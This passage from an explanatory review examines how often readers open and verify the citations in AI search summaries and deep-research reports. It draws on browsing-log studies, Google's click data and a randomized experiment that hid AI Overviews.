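# Whether readers check the sources behind AI-generated summaries and reports

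## What checking a source involves and how a reader could filter out errors

Many AI products now answer questions by searching the web and writing up what they find, and most of them attach citations (links or references to the source of a statement). The companies that make these products admit that the answers contain errors. Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* warns that the summaries on its search pages "can and will make mistakes" and advises readers to click the supporting links and look at other results too. Companies thus offer citations as the way for readers to find errors. How well this works depends on how often readers open the sources and how much they notice when they do.

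### Three kinds of cited output

An AI Overview is the AI-written summary that Google shows on many search result pages, with links to web pages as its citations. According to the trade site PPC Land, these links used to cluster at the end of the response or in a side panel. Google then began to put more of them right beside the relevant text, as Budaraju announced in *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search* (2026). For instance, a bullet point about the terrain of a Californian cycling route may link to a touring guide for the Pacific coast. On a desktop computer, pointing at the link shows the site's name or the page's title. The same links appear in AI Mode, Google's conversational search interface, which answers in generated text instead of a list of results.

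*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) compared nine chatbots as of July 2025. All nine placed references inside the running text, and most repeated them in a sidebar or footer. A reference might appear as a web address, a site's icon or a small number. The number of references ranged from about two per answer for DeepSeek to ten for Claude. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, selecting a citation in ChatGPT opens its source, and a separate "Sources" button lists the cited pages together with "other relevant links". A page on that list therefore may not support any particular sentence in the answer.

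A deep-research report is a long cited document written by an AI agent that has searched and read many web pages. OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT* describes a full-screen report with a table of contents, a section on the sources used and a history of the agent's activity. These reports also contain many more links than typical chatbot answers. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) counted the links in answers to 100 research questions. Chatbot models with web search, all from 2025 or earlier, gave between 3 and 24 links per question on average. OpenAI's deep-research agent gave 41 and Google's gave 113, so checking a report of that size in full takes hours.

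### The steps of checking

To check one sentence, a reader has to notice the citation, open it, find the relevant passage, judge whether the passage supports the sentence, judge whether the source is credible, and act on the result. Each step exposes a different kind of fault, so a reader who stops early misses those that later steps would reveal.

Readers can catch one fault, a statement with no citation, just by noticing whether a citation is there. How easily they notice citations depends partly on the interface. In a version of ChatGPT shown in Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI Makes The ChatGPT Sources Less Visible*, readers had to open a three-dot menu to find "View sources". *Attribution Gradients* (Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) points out that even a visible citation, usually a number or a short label, rarely conveys what evidence the source contains, so readers have to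 decide whether to open the source without knowing what they will find.

Opening a link can expose a fabricated citation, one that points to a work or page that does not exist, but some dead links once led to real pages. Rao and colleagues looked up every dead link in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They classed a link as hallucinated if the archive had no copy from any date, and as stale if it had one. For OpenAI's deep-research agent, 10.1% of all links failed to open and 3.5% of all links had no archived copy, so about two thirds of the dead links were real pages that had gone offline. The archive is incomplete, so a missing copy is strong evidence of fabrication but not proof.

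When a citation gives an author, a title and a journal but no link, the reader has to look the work up, because reading the citation is not enough to tell whether it is real. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes fabrications in which each part looks correct by itself: the surnames belong to real researchers in the right field who never wrote a paper together, the journal is well known but never published the article, and the title is nearly a paraphrase of a real one.

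A link that opens shows only that the page exists. The more common problem for a reader who only clicks and glances is an unsupported claim, where the cited source exists but does not contain what the AI output attributes to it. A source supports a claim if a careful reader of the source would agree that the claim is there, so checking support requires reading the source. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a set of unsolved biomedical questions for testing AI agents, checked whether each cited paper existed and then whether it supported the claim. Nearly all the cited papers existed, so a reader who only clicked the links would have accepted them. Of the citations to existing papers, one AI judge rated 15.9% as not supporting the claim, and another rated 10.6% that way. The judges read only titles and abstracts, so they may have missed support further down in some papers.

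Finding the supporting passage is often the most tedious part, since most citations lead to a whole document. A reader has to go through all of it before concluding that the passage is missing. Sometimes the cited page repeats the claim and cites another source, which the reader must then open. Kambhamettu and colleagues call this second-degree evidence.

Once a reader has found the relevant passage in a source, some citation errors are easy to see, while others require understanding the passage. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sorts incorrect citations of real papers into nine categories. A reader can spot a changed number just by comparing the two texts, such as when the source gives 30% of participants and the citing sentence gives 50%. Recognizing an overgeneralization takes understanding, such as when the source reports a difficulty with analyzing sentiment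 on Twitter and the citing sentence extends it to all social media. Understanding is also needed to recognize partial evidence, where the source supports half of a sentence and doesn't address the other half. In tests of eight AI models as citation checkers, the categories that require understanding were the hardest for all of them.

People also make such errors without AI, and the errors can last for decades. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a short letter from 1980 which reported that addiction was rare among hospital patients treated with narcotics. Authors have cited the letter more than 1,700 times, often as evidence that opioids are not addictive. A 2017 analysis found that fewer than a fifth of the citing works mentioned the restriction to hospitals. Anyone who opened the letter could have seen that it covered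 only hospital patients.

A claim can also match its source exactly and still be false, because the source is wrong or out of date. Comparing the two cannot reveal this, so the reader has to check who published the page and when, or consult a more reliable source. OpenAI advises ChatGPT users to open the source to check that it supports the answer, look at its date, and use an authoritative source when accuracy matters.

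The last step is to act on the result by deleting the claim, correcting it, or warning whoever receives it next. A reader who finds an error but forwards the report unchanged still passes the error on.

### How many errors survive

A simple model keeps these steps in order. Let E be the number of faulty claims that reach the reader. The check rate c is the share of those faulty claims that the reader examines at all. The detection rate d is the share of the examined faulty claims that the reader recognizes as faulty. If the reader removes every fault that he or she recognizes, the number that survive is

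E × (1 − c × d).

If a report makes 100 claims and 10 are faulty, a reader who examines 10% of the faulty claims and recognizes the fault in 80% of those will catch 10 × 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.8 errors on average, leaving 9.2. Other values give the following results.

| Check rate c | Detection rate d | Errors caught (of 10) | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 0.4 | 9.6 |
| 10% | 80% | 0.8 | 9.2 |
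| 10% | 100% | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| 30% | 80% | 2.4 | 7.6 |
| 90% | 80% | 7.2 | 2.8 |

When c, the share of faulty claims that a reader examines, is low, skill at judging sources makes little difference. A reader who never misjudges a source but examines only one in ten faulty claims still misses the other nine. To halve the errors at a detection rate of 80%, a reader would have to examine 62.5% of the faulty claims. The model has practical limits because it counts a wrong date and a wrong drug dose as one error each and ignores true claims that a reader rejects by mistake.

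*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on human review of AI output in high-stakes fields, uses a similar formula but combines checking and recognizing into a single probability. Separating them is useful because they seem to have different causes. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who knew more about chatbots were no more likely than others to verify an answer, but they did better when the chatbot was wrong. Their knowledge apparently raised d without changing c. Effort does not guarantee a high d either. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), Villavicencio, Pan and Wang gave 192 people difficult medical questions with AI answers, half of them wrong, along with links and a search panel. One participant who reported verifying carefully by web search got only half the answers right.

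The check rate, c, is the share of faulty claims that a reader checks. It matches the share of all claims checked only if the reader picks claims at random. A reader who checks 10 of the 100 claims at random will find one of the 10 faulty claims on average, so c = 10%. If the reader instead checks ten claims that look suspicious, and such claims are more likely to be wrong, three of them might be faulty, which makes c 30%. If the reader picks claims that look interesting, and the errors are in dull figures and dates, c may fall to 5% or even zero.

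*Auditing the Judge* (2026), a paper on choosing which AI answers to review before release, gives a formula for the error rate among unreviewed claims: p × (1 − R) / (1 − b). Here p is the share of all claims that are faulty, b is the share reviewed, and R (the same quantity as c) is the share of faulty claims that are among those reviewed. With random picking in the example, the rate is 0.10 × 0.90 / 0.90, or 10%, so the unreviewed claims are as unreliable as before. Picking claims that look suspicious lowers the rate to about 7.8%.

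Some readers say they use suspicion to decide what to check. One user quoted in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) said, "I only verify them if the answers seem wrong or unclear to me", and another spoke of gut instinct. But a well-written false claim may not seem wrong. In the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, participants who saw plain AI answers did not check the wrong ones significantly more often than the right ones. The groups that also saw an uncertainty score, either for the whole answer or for each step of its reasoning, did check wrong answers more often than right ones.

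Professionals can choose which citations to check for reasons other than how likely they are to be wrong. Fang and colleagues interviewed 12 peer reviewers, the researchers who vet papers before publication, and found that they chose citations by how important the claim was or by their own curiosity. One looked up references mainly to learn something and "not to check if that reference is right". Another skipped the related-work section whenever it read as reasonable. Choosing by importance makes sense because an error in a central claim does more harm, but it raises c only if the important claims are also the faulty ones.

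### Catching an error without opening the citation

A reader may catch an error without opening the cited source. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues asked 1,000 American chatbot users how they verify an answer. Besides reviewing the AI's sources, the options included searching online for more information, reading what others have written about the topic, asking a second chatbot, and talking to a friend or an expert. Searching online was among the most common. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues report in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) that respondents to a Google and Ad Council survey also described comparing AI output with other online resources. Using prior knowledge is quicker than any of these methods; a cardiologist, for example, may reject a wrong dose on sight.

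All these routes count toward c, which depends only on whether the reader examined the faulty claim, but they catch different errors. A separate search can expose a false claim even when its citation is real and supports it, whereas opening the citation would not. But a separate search will not reveal that a true claim cites an irrelevant source. A Google search may also return another AI-written summary, which makes it a less independent check than it seems. Readers have the least prior knowledge to check against where they most need an answer. One of the peer reviewers told Fang and colleagues, "Unless you know a lot about this field ..."

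Click records therefore measure c imperfectly, because they omit readers who check by asking a colleague and include readers who open a page out of curiosity without checking anything.

### Two views of what citations do

On one view, citations make readers an effective safeguard against errors, and the companies write as if this were true. OpenAI describes deep-research output as "easy to verify" because of its citations, and tells users always to review the linked sources before making decisions. Mistral's *Do I get access to Deep Research sources?* presents links as the way to fact-check a report's findings against the original material. On this view, readers don't need to check everything, because carefully checking the few claims on which a decision depends removes the errors that would have done damage.

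The opposing view is that citations mainly reassure readers, who take a link as a sign that the work behind the answer was sound and believe the answer more without opening anything. One of Warren and colleagues' interviewees said that a link gives the impression that "they actually went in and did research". Readers rarely click on cited sources, which fits this view, but readers who check in other ways would also produce few clicks. If suspicion prompts readers to check, a reassuring citation could even lower c, and readers would then be less likely to scrutinize a faulty claim with a link than the same claim without one.

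## Browsing records of how often people open cited sources

Browsing records suggest that people don't open most of the sources cited in AI output. Research companies collect these records from panels of volunteers whose devices log the address and time of each page they visit. Unlike surveys, the logs don't rely on people to report what they did. But they don't show why somebody opened a page, so researchers have to infer the reason.

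### Google searches with an AI Overview

The most widely quoted figures come from *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) by Pew Research Center, an American polling organization. The 900 US adults Pew tracked in March 2025 made 68,879 distinct searches and visited Google search pages 91,121 times.

The log gave the address of each search page but not what Google had displayed there. Pew therefore ran every search again in April and saved the first page of results, along with the text of any AI Overview and up to three of its citations. About 18% of the searches produced an AI Overview. Pew then took the next address in each person's log and compared it with the saved links, which gave these results:

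| What the person did next | Page with an AI Overview | Page without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a source cited in the AI Overview | about 1% | – |
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

A session counted as ended when the person left the browser for at least five seconds. In the remaining cases, roughly two thirds of all searches, people searched Google again or went to a page that was not among the saved links.

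The 1% figure is based on few clicks. If AI Overviews appeared on 18% of page visits, the same share as for distinct searches, the panel saw them about 16,400 times and clicked roughly 160 citations. That is enough data to conclude that such clicks are rare, but not enough to compare topics such as medicine and recipes.

AI Overviews may not have caused the drop from 15% to 8%, because pages with and without them tend to come from different searches. Only 8% of one- or two-word searches produced an AI Overview, against 53% of searches with ten words or more. Somebody who asks how long to boil an egg may be less likely to click a result than somebody looking for a shop's website, even without an AI Overview.

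Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, tested this explanation on the same data with a mixed-effects logistic regression. If p is the probability that a person clicks an ordinary result, the model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁A + b₂Q + b₃N + b₄L + A × (b₅Q + b₆N + b₇L) + u.

A is 1 if the page has an AI Overview and 0 if not. Q indicates whether the search begins with a question word, N indicates whether it contains both a noun and a verb, and L is its number of words. The last term, u, is the "random" effect, which varies from person to person to account for some people clicking much more than others. The model is "mixed" because it also includes effects that are the same for everyone.

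The estimate of b₁ is −0.68, so searches with an AI Overview have about half the odds of a click (e^−0.68 ≈ 0.51). The raw percentages give nearly the same ratio, 0.49, so the wording of the search explains little of the gap. The gap narrows for longer searches, and with ten extra words the odds are 39% lower instead of 49%.

A second model of the same form predicts whether the person ends the session, and the wording of the search matters more in this model. An AI Overview is associated with 61% higher odds of ending the session when the search does not begin with a question word, but only about 18% higher odds when it does. Even without an AI Overview, people end the session more often after searches that begin with a question word.

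Chapekis and colleagues make no causal claim, because their data do not include how easy each question was to answer and their regressions therefore cannot adjust for it. Agarwal and Sen later studied causation with a randomized experiment. Neither regression model covers clicks on citations, so the 1% figure is unadjusted.

Several features of the method affect that count. Pew saved only the first three citations, so it missed clicks on any others, though probably few on desktop computers, where Google highlighted at most three sources until the user asked for more. AI Overviews also change over time, and some sources that Google cited in March had probably gone by the time Pew repeated the searches in April. (The 2025 report dates the repeat searches to April 7–17 and the 2026 paper to April 10–11.) Because Pew looked only at the next address visited, it also missed people who opened an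 ordinary result, came back and then opened a citation. However, Pew's count may include some clicks on ordinary results, because when a link appeared both there and in the AI Overview, Pew credited the click to the AI Overview.

### Google's objections

Google disputes studies that report large losses of clicks. In August 2025, according to Search Engine Roundtable, it attributed such findings to "flawed methodologies, isolated examples" and to changes in traffic that came before its AI features. MediaPost's *Google Isn't Weakening Web Traffic, Says VP Of Google Search* reports that Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, argued that total clicks had stayed "relatively stable" over a year and that people who do click may stay longer on the site. Google had made a similar case in an older post, noting that zero-click searches, in which the user opens no outside website from the results page,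 can still succeed, for instance by leading to a phone call to a business.

Some of these objections don't apply to the Pew study. The panel company recruited members from a sample of postal addresses to make the panel representative, so the study is not an isolated example. Pew also compared pages within a single month, so earlier changes in traffic can't explain the difference. And total clicks can stay stable while the rate per search falls, since people may be searching more.

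The same problem affects Google's later statement that its AI features send billions of clicks to websites every week. The trade site Search Engine Journal noted that Google gave no baseline or denominator. If people saw 200 billion citations in a week and clicked 1% of them, that would be two billion clicks. Against the claim that the remaining clicks are better, *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality* (Southern, 2026) reports an experiment that found no measurable difference in time on site or in returns to the search page.

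The complaint about methodology is stronger against the comparison of 8% with 15%. Pixel Envy's blog post *Google A.I. Summaries and Search Traffic* objects that Pew grouped all pages without an AI Overview together, although some had older features, such as extracts from web pages, that also answer a question on the spot. The 15% therefore does not represent pages with only plain links. This objection does not affect the 1%, which needs no comparison group.

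The age of the data is a better reason for caution. Google has since put more links beside the text they support, which may have made people more likely to click them. *AIO Impact on Google CTR* (2026), a study of 53 brands by the marketing agency Seer Interactive, found that the long decline in clicks on ordinary results had leveled off by early 2026.

### ChatGPT sessions

The largest set of records for chatbots comes from Shi, Gu and Zhu's *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026). They used logs from October 2024 to July 2025 from Comscore, which tracks browsing on American desktop computers. They counted referrals, which are visits to outside websites that the browser's records trace back to ChatGPT or a search engine. Each ChatGPT conversation counted as one session, but returning to it after more than an hour counted as a new session.

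Of 409,133 ChatGPT sessions, 5.4% included at least one referral, compared with 31.1% of 61.7 million Google queries. The gap was somewhat wider, at 29 percentage points, in a comparison of the two services within the same household, adjusted for the week. Of the 184,030 messages that logged-in users sent in July 2025, 1.3% were followed by a referral, and 1.0% were followed by one within five minutes.

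Over the ten months, 74.4% of the households that used ChatGPT had no referral from it, compared with 9.6% of those that used Google. Much of the ChatGPT figure can be explained by light use rather than by a large group of people who never click. ChatGPT households averaged about seven recorded sessions each. If every session had the same 5.4% chance of a referral, about two thirds of households with seven sessions would have none.

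Many of the sessions had no citations to open, so the 5.4% is not the share of cited answers whose sources people opened. ChatGPT's web search was new. OpenAI offered it to paying subscribers on October 31, 2024, to other logged-in users in December and to people without an account in February 2025. Even people with access to it get no sources when they ask ChatGPT to rewrite an email, for example. The logs do not contain the conversations or show which sessions involved a search, so Shi and colleagues could not calculate a rate for cited answers alone.

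The share of sessions that involved a web search is unknown, and the click rate for those sessions depends heavily on it. If half of the sessions had involved a search, and all referrals came from those, the rate among them would be 10.8%. If only a fifth had, it would be 27%, close to the rate for Google queries. Even then, most citations would have gone unopened, because a session can contain several answers with several links each, and a single click is enough for the session to count. The monthly rate rose from about 2.6% to a peak near 6.7% as OpenAI extended search to more users, as one would expect if more sessions included links.

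The method also misses some visits. Shi and colleagues counted ordinary web pages but not document downloads, so they missed clicks that led straight to the PDF of a scientific paper, as well as visits for which the browser did not report where the user had come from. These gaps are minor for a study of web traffic, but the missing PDFs matter more for measuring whether people check sources, because many of the sources a careful reader would want to open are papers.

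The two studies' figures for Google itself show how much the counting rules matter. Pew found clicks on ordinary results after 15% of visits to pages without an AI Overview, while Shi and colleagues found referrals after 31.1% of all queries. The studies used different panels, but they also counted clicks differently. Pew required the very next address to match a link it had saved in April, whereas Shi and colleagues accepted any visit that came from Google before the next search. If Pew's stricter rule also halved the count of clicks on citations, the true figure would be about 2% instead of 1%, which is still very low.

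### Google's click data for site owners

Google can count clicks on its own citations without a panel, but for a long time it did not share the counts. In *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026), Google announced a report in Search Console, its free tool for site owners, that gave the number of times a site appeared in AI features but not the number of clicks. Site owners had to estimate clicks in other ways. One site, described in Southern's *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* (2026), opted out of the AI features to see how much traffic it would lose.

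Google added clicks to Search Console's generative AI data on December 1, 2026. *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes the definitions: an impression is one display of a link to a site in an AI feature, a click is one visit through such a link, and the click-through rate is clicks divided by impressions. The figures cover AI Overviews and AI Mode together.

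When answers contain several links, the click-through rate per link is usually lower than the rate per answer. If an answer displays ten links and one reader in twenty opens one of them, 5% of readers have opened a source, but the rate per link is 0.5%. Pew's figure of 1% of visits would be about 0.3% per link if each answer had three citations.

Alongside the data, Google claimed that half of the sites that appear daily in its AI features have a higher click-through rate there than in Search overall. Each site counts equally in that figure, whether it is a small local business or a national newspaper, so the figure does not show the rate for all links combined.

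The first click-through rates reported by site owners vary widely. Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Mode & AI Overview Click Through Rates Aren't All Bad*, pooled ten sites with 165 million impressions and found an overall rate of 0.15%, with individual sites between 0.09% and 4.74%. One site supplied 92.8% of the impressions and so largely determines the overall rate. The other nine together had a rate of about 0.7%. Schwartz's own site had a higher rate in AI features (0.7%) than in Search as a whole (0.4%), while other sites had a lower rate in AI features.

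*Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR* (Southern, 2026) also reports an early check of ten sites, where the combined click-through rate for AI features was less than half the rate for web search. In a later comparison, reported in *Google AI CTR Beat Regular CTR By Page Type, Except On Homepages* (Southern, 2026), AI features again had the lower rate across the site as a whole, but on the same pages they had the higher rate for every page type except homepages. Homepages may explain part of the difference, since people often search for a site by name and then click through to it, which raises the rate for ordinary results.

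Many of these clicks are probably not attempts to check a source. *Search Console AI Clicks* (Sanchez, 2026) reports figures for five clients of a marketing agency, all with higher click rates in AI features (1.2% to 2.8%) than in ordinary search (0.25% to 1.52%). The agency chose the sites and sells services related to AI search, so the sample is weak evidence about the web as a whole. The types of business are more informative than the rates. They include a bail bonds company, a trash can cleaner and a firm that rents out storage containers, and people who click through to these sites are more likely to be looking for a service than checking a claim.

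Wilson-Beales (2026), in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found*, found that the click rate in AI features was usually below the site's overall rate for a number of news publishers. An AI Overview can contain a row of news headlines as well as citations, and Google does not explain whether it counts clicks on those headlines. If it does, some of the recorded clicks came from people choosing a story to read rather than checking a source.

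### Low clicking before AI, and what a click can show

People seldom opened references even before AI summaries existed. For *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia*, Piccardi, Redi, Colavizza and West (2020) logged clicks on English Wikipedia's references for a month. Readers clicked a reference on about one in 300 page views (0.29%). The rate was 0.56% on desktop computers and 0.13% on mobile devices.

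The available rates count different occasions, so their order says little about which readers are more careful:

| Study | Occasion | Share with a click |
|---|---|---|
| Piccardi and colleagues | One view of a Wikipedia article | 0.29% |
| Pew Research Center | One visit to a page with an AI Overview | about 1% |
| Shi and colleagues | One message to ChatGPT, with or without a web search | 1.3% |
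| Shi and colleagues | One ChatGPT session, with or without a web search | 5.4% |
| Schwartz | One display of a link in Google's AI features, ten sites | 0.15% |

Still, the Wikipedia figure makes it hard to argue that AI has made readers unusually careless about references. More plausibly, most people treat a reference as something they could open if they needed to. This habit is less risky on Wikipedia than with a chatbot, because volunteer editors check Wikipedia's articles and their corrections reach all later readers. A chatbot may write an answer for only one person, so if that person does not check it, nobody will.

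In the Wikipedia study, readers clicked references more often on shorter articles and on lower-quality ones, which suggests that they open references mostly when the article lacks the information they want. Such readers are looking for more material and may never compare the source with the sentence that cites it. ChatGPT users commonly have the same motive. Shi and colleagues found that 24.4% of the referrals whose landing page they could classify led to a site's homepage. A homepage seldom contains the evidence for a particular statement, so most of those visits were probably not checks.

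A visit also does not show that anyone read the page. The log entry is the same whether a reader finds the relevant passage or glances at the headline and leaves. According to Google, nearly a third of clicks from its AI features go to a site that the user has not visited from Search in the past year. Readers who want to check a claim will therefore often have to judge an unfamiliar publisher too, and the log does not record whether they tried.

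Clicks also miss some checking, because readers can test an answer against a separate search, a colleague's opinion or their own knowledge without clicking a citation. Shi and colleagues found a visit to or from a search engine within half an hour before or after 79% of ChatGPT sessions. Some of those searches may have been checks on what ChatGPT had written. But the figure includes searches from before the conversation began, and people who work at a computer often use search engines for other reasons.

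Pew's denominator is also a problem because it includes every visit to a page with an AI Overview, even by people who scrolled past the summary without reading it. People who ignore a summary have no reason to check it and cannot be misled by it. The share of actual readers who opened a source must be higher than the share of visits with a click, but browsing logs cannot show how much higher.

Pew's figures still allow a rough estimate of the check rate, c. If only clicks on citations were checks, each check covered the whole AI Overview, and people checked faulty summaries as often as sound ones, c would be 1%. Readers who recognize 80% of the faults they examine would then catch fewer than one in every 100 faulty summaries. If every click on an ordinary result was also an attempt to check the summary, which is a far more generous assumption, c would rise to 9% and they would catch about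 seven. For readers to catch half of the faulty summaries, most checking would have to happen through further searches, conversations and prior knowledge, or people would have to be much more likely to suspect and check faulty summaries than sound ones.

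## A randomized experiment that removed AI summaries from Google

In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) tested whether AI Overviews cause people to click less. They hid the overviews from a random set of users and compared their clicks with those of people who still saw them. Browsing logs can't be used to determine this because Google shows overviews more often for some kinds of search than others. Agarwal and Sen published a first draft in April 2026 and a revision in June with slightly different figures and several new tests.

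### How the experiment worked

In January 2026 Agarwal and Sen recruited Americans through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Participants had to use Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser, on a desktop computer. Their browser history for the previous 20 days also had to show at least 10 visits to Google, 25 different websites and 10 active days, which ruled out people who used the computer mainly for paid surveys. According to PPC Land, 3,710 people started the screening survey and 1,065 ended up in the study. The researchers also excluded 19 people who rate search results for Google, because their searches are not typical.

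Each participant installed a browser extension that recorded searches, results pages and clicks. A random draw then decided what the person would see for the next two weeks:

| Group | People | What the extension did |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 396 | Left Google unchanged |
| Hidden overviews | 374 | Removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up |
| AI Mode | 295 | Sent every search to AI Mode |

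Because participants were assigned at random, careful and careless readers were equally likely to land in each group, as were people with easy and hard questions. The groups were similar in age, trust in AI and past browsing. If one group clicked much more than another, the extension is the only likely cause. Participants also had little chance to adjust their behavior to the researchers' expectations, because over 95% of the first two groups noticed no change to their searches or were unsure.

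For each search, Agarwal and Sen fitted the model

Y = γ + βT + ε,

where Y is an outcome such as the number of clicks to outside websites, T is 1 if the person was in the hidden-overview group and 0 if in the control group, and ε is everything else that varies between searches. In this model β is simply the difference between the two groups' averages. The April draft uses 70,132 searches, but they come from only 770 people, and one person's searches tend to resemble each other. The margins of error allow for this.

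The experiment also allowed a check on its own design, because the extension recorded whether Google had produced an overview even in the hidden-overview group. On searches without an overview, the extension had nothing to remove, so the two groups saw the same kind of page and should have clicked equally often. A gap on those searches would have pointed to some other cause, such as chance differences between the groups.

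### The effect on clicks

Google produced an overview for about 42% of searches according to the April draft, and 41% according to the June revision. The June figures below are from PPC Land.

| Outcome | Version | Overview shown | Overview hidden | Effect of showing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outbound clicks per search | April | 0.38 | 0.61 | 38% fewer |
| Outbound clicks per search | June | 0.37 | 0.62 | 39.8% fewer |
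| Zero-click searches | April | 72% | 54% | 33% more |
| Zero-click searches | June | 73% | 54% | 34.5% more |

The two groups clicked at similar rates on searches without an overview, as they should if the design worked. The control group made 0.63 clicks per search and the hidden-overview group 0.66 (April), a difference small enough to be chance.

After the two weeks, the researchers swapped the groups. Southern reports that people who began to see overviews clicked less and people who stopped seeing them clicked more. About 60% of participants still had the extension by then, so the second stage's sample is less complete, but its results make it unlikely that the first result came from chance differences between the groups. RevScope's *Google's AI Overviews cut clicks to websites by 40%* (2026) mentions another experiment, by Wang and colleagues, in which removing Google's AI features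 for 1,100 people also raised clicks to publishers.

Nearly all of the effect came from overviews at the top of the page, where Google put more than 80% of them. In the April draft, hiding a top overview raised clicks from 0.32 to 0.60 per search, and the first ordinary result gained the most. Hiding an overview further down barely changed clicks (0.68 against 0.69). Moving overviews down might not bring the clicks back, though, because Google chose the positions and may have placed overviews lower on searches where people wanted to visit a website anyway.

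The effect also varied by type of search. In the June revision, showing an overview reduced clicks by 0.26 per search on informational searches, which made up 71% of the total. Agarwal and Sen found no clear effect on searches for a particular website or for something to buy, although they had fewer of those. The lost clicks came mainly from searches in which people wanted to learn something and could be misled by a false statement in the overview.

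Google has argued that overviews mostly eliminate visits that people would have abandoned immediately. The June revision tests this by measuring how often people pressed the back button, how often a visit ended within ten seconds without interaction, and how long people stayed. None of these differed measurably between the groups. In both, about four in ten clicks that opened in the same tab led back to the results, and roughly 18% of visits ended within ten seconds. If people who still clicked after seeing an overview were mostly checking a detail, their visits might be shorter than usual. They were not, though time on a page is a crude measure of what people did there.

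### Why the AI Mode results are only exploratory

Many people in the AI Mode group removed the extension or installed another one that restored ordinary results. Those who stayed probably minded AI Mode least, so random assignment no longer ensures that they are comparable to the other groups.

In the April version, people who stayed made 0.36 outbound clicks per search, compared with 0.52 for the control group across all its searches. The true gap may be wider, because Agarwal and Sen counted a whole AI Mode conversation as one search, no matter how many questions the person asked. In the June revision, this group also rated its overall satisfaction with Google 1.14 points lower on a five-point scale.

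### How often people opened a cited source

Most of the clicks in these results went to ordinary links. Radsch (2026), in *No Cure Without Evidence?*, who served as discussant when the researchers presented the paper, puts the share that went to citations inside the overview at about 7% of outbound clicks on searches with an overview. The number of citation clicks per search is then

0.37 × 0.07 ≈ 0.026,

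or about one for every 39 searches. The share of searches in which somebody opened a cited source can't be higher than 2.6%, and it is lower if some people opened two. In the April draft, the average control participant made about 16 outbound clicks from searches with an overview over the two weeks, so 7% comes to roughly one cited source per person per fortnight.

The 7% is approximate. In an article for ProMarket, Agarwal and Sen give "about 8% of all clicks", which would mean 0.030 citation clicks per search, or one for every 34 searches. "All clicks" could also include clicks from searches without an overview, in which case the rate would be about one for every ten searches. One for every 39 is the better estimate because Radsch's description is more specific.

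People in the experiment opened citations more often per search than Pew's panel did (2.6% against 1%), but citations drew a smaller share of their clicks, about 7% against 11%. The 11% comes from Pew's count of one click on a citation for every eight on ordinary results. In *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, Sen told the podcast host Seufert that the share of clicks going to citations was "about 7 or 8%" and higher than Pew's figure, but Pew's 1% is a share of page visits.

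The share probably varies a lot between websites. The site Southern described, which opted out of Google's AI features, estimated that those features had supplied 21% of its clicks from Google. That estimate covers AI Mode as well as overviews, and the site made it months after the experiment, by which time Google had added more links to its AI answers.

The experiment supports a somewhat higher estimate of the check rate, c, than Pew's data did. Under the same assumptions, if only citation clicks counted as checks, c would be at most 2.6% and readers would catch about two of every 100 faulty overviews. If every search with an outbound click included a check, c would be 27% and readers would catch about 22.

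People could also check an overview by searching again. If many did, the control group, which saw overviews, should have searched more than the group without them. Control participants averaged 98 searches in two weeks, about five more than the others (April). The standard error was 8.6, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 22 more searches in the control group to 12 fewer. The experiment therefore shows no sign of widespread checking by further search, but it isn't precise enough to rule it out. Overviews may also save people some searches, which would offset any extra ones made to check.

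### Why the baselines differ but the drop does not

Studies disagree widely about how often people click when no overview is on the page:

| Study | Share with a click | What counted as a click |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 15% of visits to pages without an overview | The next address matched a saved ordinary result |
| Shi and colleagues, using Comscore's logs | 31.1% of all Google queries | Any visit from Google before the next search |
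| Agarwal and Sen | 46% of searches with the overview hidden | Any click to an outside website from the results page |

Much of the spread probably comes from these counting rules. Pew also divided by visits to search pages, so returning to the same results counted as a second visit, whereas Agarwal and Sen divided by unique searches. The participants also differed, because the experiment admitted only active desktop users.

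The relative drop is less sensitive to such differences. Suppose people click on a share a of pages with an overview and a share b of pages without one, and a study records only a fraction k of those clicks. It will report ka and kb, which are both too low, but their ratio is still a/b. In Pew's data, clicks on ordinary results were 47% less common on pages with an overview. In the experiment, an overview reduced clicks by roughly 45%, not counting the 7% of clicks that went to citations.

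The two results might not have agreed, because Pew compared different searches with each other. The April draft suggests why this mattered so little. With overviews hidden, people clicked almost as often in searches that would have shown one (0.61) as in the others (0.66). Pew's kind of comparison, applied to the control group alone, would have found 40% fewer clicks in searches with an overview, very close to the experimental 38%.

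### A second causal design: visits to Wikipedia

*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) used the staggered release of Google's AI Overviews, rather than an experiment, to estimate their effect. Google began testing overviews in the United States on March 22, 2024, and brought them to India, Japan, Brazil and Indonesia on August 15. Between those dates, many readers of English Wikipedia could see overviews, while most readers of the Hindi, Japanese, Portuguese and Indonesian editions could not.

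The researchers used a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (English after − English before) − (others after − others before).

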